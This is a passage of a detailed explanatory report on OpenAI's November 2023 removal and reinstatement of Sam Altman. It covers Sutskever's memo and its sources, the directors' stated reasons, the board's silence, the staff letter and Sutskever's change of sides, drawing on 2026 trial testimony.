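In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Sutskever had compiled roughly 70 pages of memos from Slack messages, personnel documents and other internal records, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. This probably doesn't conflict with the 52-page figure, because the 70 pages covered both Altman and Brockman, while the 52 pages were about Altman. Sutskever testified that he had also written a similar memo about Brockman and sent it to the board. If the magazine counted both memos, the one about Brockman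 was about 18 pages long.

Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) noted that the investigation also used memos by Dario Amodei. These were separate from Sutskever's.

### Where the evidence came from

Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Many of the accompanying claims also came from her.

| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Whom he did not ask |
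|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's view of the safety review | Murati, with screenshots | Kwon |
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer | Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Murati, with screenshots | Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman |
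| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would run | His own experience | |

The claim about Y Combinator had passed through Murati and then Sutskever before the independent directors read it. Sutskever didn't check it with Lightcap. When Eddy asked why he hadn't asked Brockman about Stripe, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

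The memo recommended that its readers talk to certain people, including two OpenAI employees, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had, and he never discussed it with the other directors. The memo also named another employee, Peter Welinder, as a witness. To Sutskever's knowledge, neither he nor any other director spoke to Welinder about these matters.

His testimony can't rule out that the independent directors made inquiries he didn't know about. They did hear from Murati directly, but that was a weak check on the memo because she was also the source of most of it. Sutskever's and Murati's accounts were therefore partly the same evidence, though to a director in November 2023 they would have looked like two senior executives who had separately reached the same conclusion. The worked example with a shared signal shows how little extra votes add when voters rely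 on the same evidence.

The memo still contained more than Murati's word. It included texts between Altman and Brockman, which Sutskever thought had also come from Murati. A screenshot of a message Altman wrote is evidence of what he wrote, whoever passes it on. But the directors couldn't see anything Murati hadn't passed on, and they didn't know what Kwon and Altman would have said about the messages.

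Sutskever came to see this as a weakness in how he had reached his conclusion, though he did not take back the conclusion itself. At the time, he thought he knew whether Altman had supported or opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo to the Deployment Safety Board. In the deposition, he said that in hindsight he hadn't known, and that he still didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said he had not, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He said second-hand knowledge could be very useful as "an invitation for further investigation".

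### What each director gave as reasons

**Sutskever's** reasons were mostly about Altman's management and honesty. Apart from the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, the parts of the memo discussed in his deposition were about how Altman treated senior colleagues. In court he connected this to safety, saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. On this view, an organisation does everything worse, including safety work, when its executives can't trust each other.

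Murati described her concerns as "completely management related". She said that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She wanted him to lead clearly and to stop undermining her. Her material made up much of the memo, which helps explain why it was more about management than about the risks of AI.

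Toner said that no single cause led to the removal. She and the others spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also mentioned his manipulation of the board's processes and the management problems that Sutskever and Murati had described. She testified that those two had significantly added to concerns the board already had.

Some of her evidence involved neither of them. She found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, as she had already said in an interview covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). This didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board knowing little, but it made her think that Altman wasn't motivated to help the directors oversee him.

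At a dinner with founders and investors, D'Angelo heard questions about the structure of the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invested in other companies. He emailed the board to find out more, and the directors then learned that Altman owned the fund. Toner was concerned that Altman hadn't told them, since he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund.

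**McCauley** listed her "buckets of concerns" as resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders, according to Piedmont Exedra. She had joined the board in November 2018 and had been "cautiously optimistic" about its structure, which depended on managers keeping the board informed. She described repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour and real doubts about whether the directors could believe him. She also thought others at OpenAI were copying him. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) takes its headline from this part of the testimony.

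A lawyer also put six incidents to McCauley one at a time, and she agreed that each had played a part:

- Altman delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board. (McCauley's own wording was milder: the failure to add directors had "exacerbated" the concerns.)
- He said that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
- He didn't tell the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without a safety review.
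- He didn't tell them before the release of ChatGPT.
- He misreported McCauley's opinion about Toner's seat.
- He said that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a safety review.

Four of these complaints concern safety reviews or safety expertise, but none is a claim that a particular model was dangerous. Five are that Altman said something untrue or left something out. This mattered so much to McCauley because of safety. She expected the stakes to get "a lot higher", and a board can't judge whether the next model is safe to release unless it can rely on what the chief executive tells it.

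The last incident on the list is the one in the memo's section about Kwon, and McCauley said that the directors had seen "screenshots to that effect". The directors seem to have learned of the others from their own dealings with Altman, or from what Toner and D'Angelo found out. McCauley and Toner therefore had a case against Altman that did not depend on Murati, though it was mostly about how he treated the board, and they might not have acted on it without hearing from his executives.

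**D'Angelo's** reasons are the hardest to establish, because the testimony about him comes from his colleagues. He probably asked for the screenshots, he uncovered the ownership of the startup fund, and he had survived an attempt to remove him from the board seven months earlier. These facts suggest that he cared about oversight, though he could also have resented Altman, and they don't show how much weight he gave to AI safety.

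### The vote

According to Field, the four directors signed a document on 16 November 2023 that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. This supports the account that they decided on Thursday and told Altman on Friday.

With Altman and Brockman opposed, each of the four had a veto. Sutskever had the most to lose by signing. Heath puts his vested OpenAI shares at about $4 billion, citing texts between Altman, Lightcap and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Sutskever testified that on the day after the firing he was not worried about losing his shares.

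When Eddy asked Sutskever about the process, he said that it "was rushed", although four vetoes would normally slow a decision down. He blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He can't have meant that the directors were new, since McCauley had served for five years and D'Angelo for more than four. The process could be rushed even though Sutskever had been considering removal for a year, because he could not have pursued it with the independent directors until late in 2023, and the group went from its first conversations to a signed document that same autumn.

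Murati judged the process more harshly. Robertson and colleagues reported that she testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", although she had supplied much of the evidence and the directors had chosen her to replace Altman. Toner thought Murati had failed to understand that she had a "pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision herself".

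## Little consultation before the removal, little explanation after

### Who knew in advance

Toner said in a 2024 interview that she and the other three directors had told essentially no one except their lawyers before they dismissed Altman.

They also had to tell Murati, since she was going to take over. Brockman wrote on X that she had found out on Thursday, the night before the announcement. The news can't have been a complete surprise to her, because she and Sutskever had already discussed removing Altman. He testified that he had probably shown her the finished memo, though he did not definitely remember doing so. He showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it to the directors.

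Brockman, who chaired the board, had at most five minutes' warning, according to a comment by the technology writer John Gruber based on Brockman's own account. The comment appears in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a blog post collecting reports and reactions from those days. Axios reported that Microsoft learned of the removal about a minute before the public did.

Toner testified that the directors had no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers, as Lopatto reported in The Verge's updates from the trial. They also did not let Altman or Brockman give their side, and they did not pull either man's personnel file. Even Zilis, who had left the board that year with her own complaints about Altman, wrote in her message of support to him that she had "no idea what's going on".

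### The case for secrecy

Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because, if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner likewise said in 2024 that she had expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine the board as soon as he suspected anything.

This fear was reasonable because Altman had to win over only one of the four. Sutskever was a plausible target, since he had agreed with Altman about Toner's seat as recently as October. He did change sides once the pressure came. According to his deposition, which Heath quotes, he withdrew his support for the firing because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". If Altman or his allies had made that argument to him a week earlier, he probably would not have provided the fourth signature.

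But Sutskever's reversal is also the best argument against the secrecy. He changed his mind within three days because he saw how the company reacted, which shows that he didn't have enough information when he voted. By preventing Altman from lobbying them, the directors also lost the information his lobbying would have given them.

Sutskever testified that he had not expected OpenAI's employees "to feel strongly either way". Keach Hagey wrote that Sutskever expected them to cheer, which he denied. Either expectation was badly wrong, possibly because of the people he talked to. For a year he had discussed Altman with Murati, who had serious complaints, and later with three directors who had complaints of their own. He had much less reason to hear from the hundreds of employees who had no complaints about Altman.

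Employees also had an obvious financial reason to care. OpenAI was about to let them sell some of their stakes, and two analysts, Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball, wrote that this would have been worth more than $10 million for key employees. The directors could have worked out that employees would be upset to lose the sale without telling anyone that they planned to remove Altman. Three days after the firing, The Information suggested that next time the board should "do some research" on how the groups it depended on might react.

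The directors could have done some of this research in secret, such as reading the terms of the share sale and asking their lawyers what Microsoft was entitled to do. But Microsoft worked closely with Altman, so asking it whether it would accept a new chief executive would have created a serious risk that he would hear about it. Speaking to Kwon, Lightcap and the other people whose words the memo reported second-hand would have carried the same risk, though each of these conversations would have improved the evidence.

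The fear of a leak also doesn't explain what happened after the vote. Once all four directors had signed, Altman could no longer shut down the discussions. The directors could have called Microsoft and the senior executives with a prepared explanation, even if only an hour or two before the public announcement. They could also have put Altman on leave while someone outside the company checked the memo. He would have fought that too, as he fought the dismissal, but the directors would have been defending an inquiry instead of a final decision.

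### Three words in a press release

In its announcement on Friday 17 November, the board accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities and that it had lost confidence in him. The announcement gave no example and did not indicate what he had been less than candid about.

The board's charge matched what the directors later said under oath, since nearly all of the six incidents McCauley described were about Altman's candour. But a reader in November 2023 could not tell whether the board was accusing Altman of hiding a crime or of making a misleading remark about someone's opinion.

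The directors had a good reason to leave out some of the evidence, because the memo's examples would have exposed Murati and drawn other employees into the dispute. But they could have published two other facts without naming any employee. They knew firsthand that nobody had told them about the release of ChatGPT, and they had learned who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund from an email exchange that included Altman. Altman would have disputed the importance of both facts, but the staff would have had something specific to argue about.

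The statement also described the decision as the result of "a deliberative review process". This is hard to reconcile with the testimony of Sutskever, who called the process rushed and knew of no conversations with several of the witnesses named in his memo. The directors had certainly deliberated among themselves, but most readers would expect a review to include hearing from the accused.

The directors announced in their statement that Brockman would stay on as an employee, but that plan lasted only hours. It depended on his cooperation, and they had not asked him beforehand.

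Because the board had explained so little, other people offered explanations, and *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* records several. The Information reported that employees had been arguing over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. The journalist Kara Swisher heard about tension over Altman's and Brockman's influence, and about a developer conference at which Altman had pushed "too far, too fast". Bloomberg reported that Altman had been seeking tens of billions of dollars from Middle Eastern funds for a chip company. Reuters later described a letter in which researchers warned the board of a dangerous discovery, but a source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the removal.

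Only the first of these seems close to the testimony, and even it fits loosely. McCauley's complaints were about whether Altman told the truth about safety reviews, not whether OpenAI should slow down.

### What the board said when people asked

At an emergency meeting on Friday afternoon, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". He said it wasn't, and that the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which was to make sure that OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone. His answer did not explain what Altman had done to make the board act.

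Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told staff in a memo that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything in OpenAI's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. He called it a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. This would have reassured customers and investors, but it made the firing seem even less necessary. Ruling out safety practices is also hard to reconcile with McCauley's later list, in which Altman's statements about safety reviews appear three times.

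Sutskever eventually passed on two examples he had reportedly received from the board. In one, Altman had given two people the same project. In the other, he had told two directors different things about an employee. Employees found these explanations baffling, a person familiar with the discussions said, and the common view inside the company was still that the board had staged a coup.

The first example may be a shortened version of the memo's story about Pachocki, the researcher whom Altman had supposedly set against Sutskever. Without the context, it sounds like ordinary bad management. The directors' case rested on a pattern, which two small examples couldn't show. They needed to publish most of the evidence or find someone the staff trusted to vouch for it.

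In another statement on Sunday, quoted by Field, the board stood by its decision as "the only path to advance and defend the mission" and said that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". This explained the harm more clearly than Friday's statement, since it showed why a board might dismiss someone for lack of candour alone, but it still gave no example. Murati texted Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that she was "not putting" her name on something, apparently this statement.

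The directors were also negotiating that weekend, which made their firmness less convincing. A source close to Altman told The Verge that the board had agreed in principle to resign and bring him back, but had then hesitated. On Sunday night Altman asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Both accounts came from Altman's side, which had an interest in describing the talks this way. But if the board was discussing his return, employees could reasonably wonder how serious its unpublished reasons for removing him were.

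### Murati and the missing explanation

The board may have stayed silent for several reasons, the most important of which involves Murati. According to Hagey, the directors felt they couldn't reveal how much of their evidence had come from her. They were also counting on her to calm the employees while they looked for a permanent chief executive, and naming her as a source would have made it very hard for her to lead them.

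This gave the directors a problem they never solved. Murati could have made the decision credible by telling her colleagues what she had told the board, but she was not willing to speak first. If the board protected her, the staff heard only from directors they hardly knew. Toner testified that Murati had told the board she didn't want to serve as interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" the decision, which Toner thought only Murati could do.

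Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realize "that she was the wind", a line from the trial that Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* highlighted. Toner also called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive".

Murati took an active part in events from Sunday onwards. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. When he asked whether things were going well or badly, she answered "Directionally very bad". She told him what the directors were planning and said she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". By then she had tried to rehire Altman, and she told him that D'Angelo knew about it. Early on Monday she texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Her signature was the first on the staff letter,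 whose complaints included the board's decision to replace her.

One of her messages is hard to reconcile with her later criticism of the board. She told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". In her deposition she said that their process couldn't be trusted and "wasn't transparent", as Robertson and colleagues reported. Both statements may be true, since in the deposition she could have been thinking of what the directors told everyone else. But she had heard the reasons herself, and had supplied many of them.

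Murati's explanation is that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She did not withdraw her criticisms of Altman, and she testified that the problems continued after he returned. She seems to have believed that he managed people badly and that dismissing him in this way would destroy the company. Those beliefs are consistent, but they don't explain why she let her colleagues go on thinking that the board had almost no grounds for removing him.

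Toner's account should also be read with some caution. She lost her seat because the plan failed, and blaming Murati draws attention away from the directors' own mistake. They chose a successor without making sure that she would defend the decision in public. Murati had asked Altman to change how he worked more than a year earlier, and she had talked to the directors about his conduct, but neither was a promise to lead the company after they fired him. If the plan couldn't work without her support, the directors should have secured it before they signed. If she had refused, they would have learned that the plan didn't work.

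The threat of lawsuits gave the directors another reason to say little. A detailed public accusation of dishonesty might have given Altman grounds to sue them. Reuters reported on Monday that some investors were already exploring legal action against the board. Altman was worried about being sued too, and wrote to Murati that the directors might be "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me". Lawyers usually tell clients in this position to keep quiet. That advice protects directors in court, but these directors were about to lose control of the company within days, long before any court could hear a case.

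The lack of explanation continued after the crisis. When Toner left the board, she posted that she had "enormous respect for the OpenAI team" and wished the new directors well, but she didn't mention Altman (Robison, 2023). Toner gave her first full public account six months later.

### "Consistent with the mission"

That weekend, OpenAI's executives met the directors and told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. According to Sutskever, they added that its destruction would be inconsistent with OpenAI's mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever remembered her putting it "even more directly than that".

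The Wall Street Journal had reported the exchange in November 2023, with Toner saying, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." Sutskever, who was in the meeting, testified about it nearly two years later, and his version agrees with the newspaper's on everything important.

Toner's answer was defensible as a statement about OpenAI's founding documents, since the directors' duty was to humanity and not to the company. OpenAI's Charter even promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping, so OpenAI had already accepted that its own survival wasn't the goal.

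But the executives were asking about that particular weekend. Sutskever made the same distinction when OpenAI's lawyer asked him about it. He could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

The main difficulty with Toner's position is that if OpenAI had collapsed, the same people would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no charity could overrule the shareholders. Microsoft had offered to hire the staff and, as the analyst Ben Thompson pointed out, already had a perpetual licence to everything OpenAI had developed short of AGI. Someone who thought AI development was moving too fast could reply that the disruption would at least slow it down. Patel and Nishball estimated that Altman and Brockman would have lost more than a year by starting a new company from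 nothing, but thought that joining Microsoft would avoid most of this delay. The reply was therefore strongest before Microsoft made its offer, and the meeting may have taken place before then.

Toner gave a version of her reasoning to the Wall Street Journal in December 2023. She said a lawyer for OpenAI had warned the directors that they could be in breach of their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart, which she understood as pressure to resign. She replied that OpenAI was an unusual organisation and the nonprofit's mission came first. This is a more limited claim than the one in the meeting. She was arguing that the directors were allowed to risk the company for the sake of the mission, which leaves open whether the company's collapse would have done any good.

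Whatever she meant, the remark hurt the board's position because it suggested that the executives' threat didn't matter. Murati told Altman on Sunday night that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi". Murati was by then working against the directors, so her summary is weak evidence of what they thought and better evidence of what OpenAI's management believed about them. Employees who believed the same thing had little reason to wait for a fuller explanation.

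### The talks with Anthropic and the choice of Shear

With Murati unwilling to continue and the executives threatening to leave, the directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would have run the combined company.

Sutskever dated the proposal to Saturday 18 November, or possibly Sunday. He heard about it from Toner on a board call, and a call with Anthropic's leaders followed. Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person took part. He remembered that they were excited about the idea but also described practical problems.

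The accounts differ on who started the contact with Anthropic. Sutskever didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reported during the crisis that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei. After the deposition became public, Toner wrote on X that she "wasn't the one who made" the call happen, in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. These accounts could all be true if another director, or someone acting for the board, made the first call.

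Sutskever and Toner also disagree about who wanted the merger. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about it and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner said he was wrong and that the others had not been in favour. In her own deposition she called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

The gap may be smaller than it looks. When the lawyer pressed him, Sutskever couldn't definitely remember anyone arguing for the merger and said only that none of the others were "unsupportive". He hated the idea, so he might easily have mistaken his colleagues' willingness to discuss it for support. He gave no reason for his opposition beyond not wanting a merger. But he thought Altman should have refused outright when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research, and the merger would have put Amodei in charge of the whole company.

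The talks ended almost at once. Sutskever thought Anthropic had raised practical obstacles but didn't know what they were. The Marketing AI Institute suggests both companies' agreements with investors got in the way. This guess is sensible because OpenAI depended on Microsoft, and Anthropic had partnerships with Google and Amazon.

The sequence of events also counts against the lawyer's suggestion that ties to Anthropic might explain Toner's vote. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a brief summary of a news story about the testimony, Toner explained that the board turned to more extreme options because Murati would not stay and the whole executive team was threatening to resign. If the directors had fired Altman to merge with Anthropic, they are unlikely to have made Murati interim chief executive first, or to have waited until a phone call the next day to discuss the practical obstacles.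 They seem much more likely to have improvised the merger talks after their only plan failed.

Late on Sunday the board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, to run the company. Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy". Shear had written publicly that if AI development was at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2. This view made him acceptable to directors who worried about AI, but to employees it seemed to confirm the theory that the board had fired Altman for moving too fast.

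Shear said this theory was wrong. In a public statement when he took the job, he wrote that he had checked the reasons for the change beforehand and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He didn't say what the reasons were. By Tuesday, Bloomberg was reporting that he had told people he would leave unless the directors could explain their reasons to him in writing.

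## The staff letter and Altman's return

By Monday morning, 20 November, hours after the directors chose Shear, most of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft.

The directors had already faced several ultimatums that weekend. Zvi's timeline includes two deadlines for them to resign, at 5 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday and again on Sunday. They did not resign at either. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told them the executive team would quit unless they explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. On Sunday the executives invited Altman to the office, where he posted a picture of his visitor's pass. He met the board there, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, although Zvi thought the directors were not in the building.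 They may have joined by video.

### What the employees demanded

The employees demanded that all current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Hurd had left the board earlier that year.

The employees first wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which did not commit them to leaving. Two sentences later, they wrote that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands. Someone who signed could have had either version of the threat in mind.

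The signatories wrote that the directors weren't competent to oversee OpenAI and had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. They accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith and of replacing Murati against the company's interests. They also quoted Toner's remark that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission".

The employees did not write in their letter that Altman had been honest with the board, so people who had complained about him could sign it without contradicting themselves. Two of them signed, Murati first and Sutskever twelfth, although Sutskever was one of the directors whose resignation the employees demanded.

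Lightcap, Kwon and Bob McGrew, who signed the letter second, third and seventh, had all appeared in Sutskever's memo against Altman. They could have agreed with parts of the memo and still thought the firing was a disaster, so their signatures don't show that the memo was wrong.

### From 505 signatures to 747

Employees began circulating the letter on Monday, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), and the count rose so quickly that reports from the same day disagree. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 signers, while B99.9 FM's *600 employees of OpenAI protest ouster of ex-CEO Sam Altman* was out of date by the time other outlets were reporting 650. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave the highest count, and Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023)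 gave a lower one the next day.

| Signatures | Share of 770 employees | Time of the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 505 | 66% | Monday, early | Zvi |
| 600 | 78% | Monday, later | B99.9 FM |
| About 650 | 84% | Monday, later | Zvi |
| 747 | 97% | End of Monday | The Irish Times |
| At least 725 | 94% | Published Tuesday | Good Morning America |

Good Morning America's figure was a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the higher one. The often-quoted total of 745 out of 770 is two short of 747 and probably comes from the same list at a slightly different time. All the later counts are consistent with "more than 700", but none is consistent with "over 750", which may come from confusing the number of signers with the number of employees, reported by some outlets as about 750.

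The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but a few false names would barely change a total this high. By the highest count of signatures, 23 employees did not sign, though some may have been on leave.

### Why the threat was credible

When hundreds of people threaten to resign together, each risks giving up a salary while the others stay. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff removed much of that risk.

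Nadella announced at 2:53 a.m. Eastern time on Monday, still Sunday night in San Francisco, that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft with some of their colleagues to lead a new AI research team. Altman would be the group's chief executive. Nadella suggested that it could keep its own identity, as GitHub and LinkedIn had after Microsoft bought them. He also promised to provide the necessary resources quickly. AI researchers mainly need computing power, which Microsoft already supplied to OpenAI.

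The group's other leaders were to include Jakub Pachocki, who had led the work on GPT-4. The memo alleged that Altman had set him against Sutskever, so he was another person mentioned in the directors' evidence who took Altman's side.

According to the letter, Microsoft had promised positions for all OpenAI employees. Windows Central reported that Microsoft was preparing to put them in LinkedIn's offices. Since Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, the employees could have continued much of the same work under the same managers.

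Microsoft was well placed whatever the directors did. In the same post, Nadella wrote that he remained committed to the partnership with OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear. If the directors held out, he could hire the people who had built the technology, and if they gave in, Altman would return to a company in which Microsoft had invested billions. A mass move would still have been expensive for Microsoft, which would have had to pay hundreds of new employees while its stake in OpenAI lost value.

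Nadella also had no reason to defend the directors' decision. He testified in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about Altman's supposed lack of candour, and he called the firing "amateur city", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

Murati testified that competitors, including Google's DeepMind and Musk's AI companies, were also trying to recruit OpenAI's staff, according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays a Forbes report and adds that uniting employees around Microsoft and Salesforce became a key part of Murati's plan to keep the company together. On this account, the employees threatened to leave as a group partly to avoid leaving one at a time for different companies.

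Nobody knows how many of the 747 employees who signed would have gone to Microsoft, because they never had to decide. Some might have stayed or taken jobs elsewhere. But the directors had reason to take the threat seriously even if they doubted some of the signatories. If even a third had left, including the executives and leading researchers, Shear would have had great difficulty running what remained of the company.

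### What the share sale was worth

OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could usually turn their stakes into cash only when the company arranged a sale to investors, known as a tender offer. One was due to close within weeks at a valuation of $86 billion, and investors wanted to buy more shares than were on offer.

Suppose an employee had a stake worth 0.01 percent of the company and could sell a quarter of it. The table shows what she would have had under three outcomes. The figures ignore tax and OpenAI's caps on profits.

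| What happens | Value of her whole stake | Cash from selling a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| The sale goes ahead at $86 billion | $8.6 million | $2.15 million |
| A later sale values OpenAI at a third of that | $2.9 million | $0.7 million |
| The staff leave and nobody wants to buy | Close to nothing | Nothing |

The directors had put this money at risk without explaining why, and bringing Altman back was the quickest way to secure it. The Information later reported that the sale would continue after his return.

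Money explains the employees' demand better than their threat to leave. If they had all moved to Microsoft, they would have destroyed most of the value of their own stakes, unless Microsoft compensated them. An employee who cared only about the share sale would have signed the letter and hoped that the directors gave in before she had to leave. Many signers may have been in this position, but the directors could not tell them apart from those who meant to leave.

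### What the signatures are evidence of

Employees might also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, fear for the company, anger at the directors or pressure from colleagues. The signatures alone don't show which of these motives they had, but some other evidence helps.

In a 2024 interview summarised by Windows Central, Toner offered an explanation for why employees signed. She said people at OpenAI had told them that the company would fail without Altman, and that some who did not want him back feared retaliation because he seemed almost certain to return. She had an obvious reason to think that the staff hadn't freely rejected her, but the list of signers makes her account plausible. The first three signers were the chief technology officer, the chief operating officer and another senior executive, so an employee deciding whether to sign could probably see that the people who ran the company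 already had.

The pressure was public as well. After the letter came out, many employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X. The Guardian described the posts as a show of solidarity, and no doubt they were, but they also made it easier to notice who had stayed silent.

The last few hundred signatures are weaker evidence than the first few hundred that employees thought the board was wrong. Once two thirds of the staff had signed, anyone still undecided faced the prospect of staying at a company that could barely function if everyone else left. Even an employee who thought the directors had been right might have signed for that reason.

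Most signers also had no first-hand knowledge of some of the letter's accusations. Only the executives and directors heard Toner's remark about the mission, and only they knew whether the board was negotiating in bad faith. The other signers relied on what the executives told them, so on these points their signatures are correlated evidence, like the claims that Sutskever's memo took from Murati.

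The complaint about the missing explanation is different, because every employee could confirm it. According to WIRED's first report of the letter, *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, many people inside OpenAI did not know the precise reason for the removal. They did know that the board had dismissed their chief executive, given them almost no reasons and then replaced his successor within two days. A reasonable person with no loyalty to Altman and no shares to sell could conclude from this that the directors were not up to the job.

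Jan Leike's reaction suggests that many employees sincerely disagreed with the board. He and Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. This made him a likely ally of the directors, but he posted that he had worked on the crisis all weekend and that the board should resign.

Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote on X that everyone at OpenAI was united and that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". He may have written this out of loyalty, but an employee with no particular affection for Altman could have made the same prediction about the company.

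Later events don't settle how strong the loyalty was. In September 2024, Fortune (2024) judged that the slogan about OpenAI's people was "aging poorly" because so many of them had left, including Murati and Sutskever. Goldman (2025) reported that twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, and that one called Altman a "person of low integrity". It isn't clear whether any of the twelve had signed the letter, and any who had may have changed their minds about Altman since then.

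The signatures are therefore good evidence that the staff had lost confidence in the directors and feared for the company. They don't help much in determining whether Altman had misled the board, because the employees hadn't seen the evidence and didn't have to judge it to sign the letter.

### Sutskever changes sides

On Friday, Sutskever had defended the firing to employees as the board doing its duty. Even then, when someone asked whether "backroom removals" were a good way to govern such an important company, he agreed that there was "a not ideal element to it".

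At 8:15 a.m. Eastern time on Monday, Ilya Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his "participation in the board's actions". He wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. Altman reposted the message with three hearts.

In court in May 2026, Sutskever called his change of sides a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a long, desperate pass at the end of a game. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed", he said, according to Observer. Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*, which cites Forbes, also applies the phrase to his signing of the letter. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* applies it more loosely to "the situation", in a passage about his worries over Altman's leadership, so readers could think he meant the firing. He much more likely meant signing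 the letter, since he explained that as a last desperate attempt to save the company.

He never said he had been wrong about Altman. In court he criticized the process, including the board's acceptance of "legal advice that wasn't very good", as WIRED reported. Between Friday and Monday he had changed his mind about what the firing would do to OpenAI, and this was enough to reverse his view of whether to fire Altman.

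What convinced him is less clear. According to Reuters, he testified that he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman, Brockman and other employees. If he read the letter before signing it, he must have known by then, since it describes the plan. But the executives had been telling the directors in person that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and those meetings probably influenced him more than anything he read.

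He also had shares worth billions of dollars to protect, though he denied worrying about them. He told the court that he felt he had put his life into OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed". Both motives favored the decision he made, so it doesn't show which was stronger.

Sutskever could have stopped the removal alone before the vote, but his change of side afterwards was not enough to bring Altman back. The board now had four members, so if the majority rule in the 2016 bylaws still applied, reversing the removal took three votes, and he needed two of the three independent directors to agree.

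### Whether OpenAI would have fallen apart

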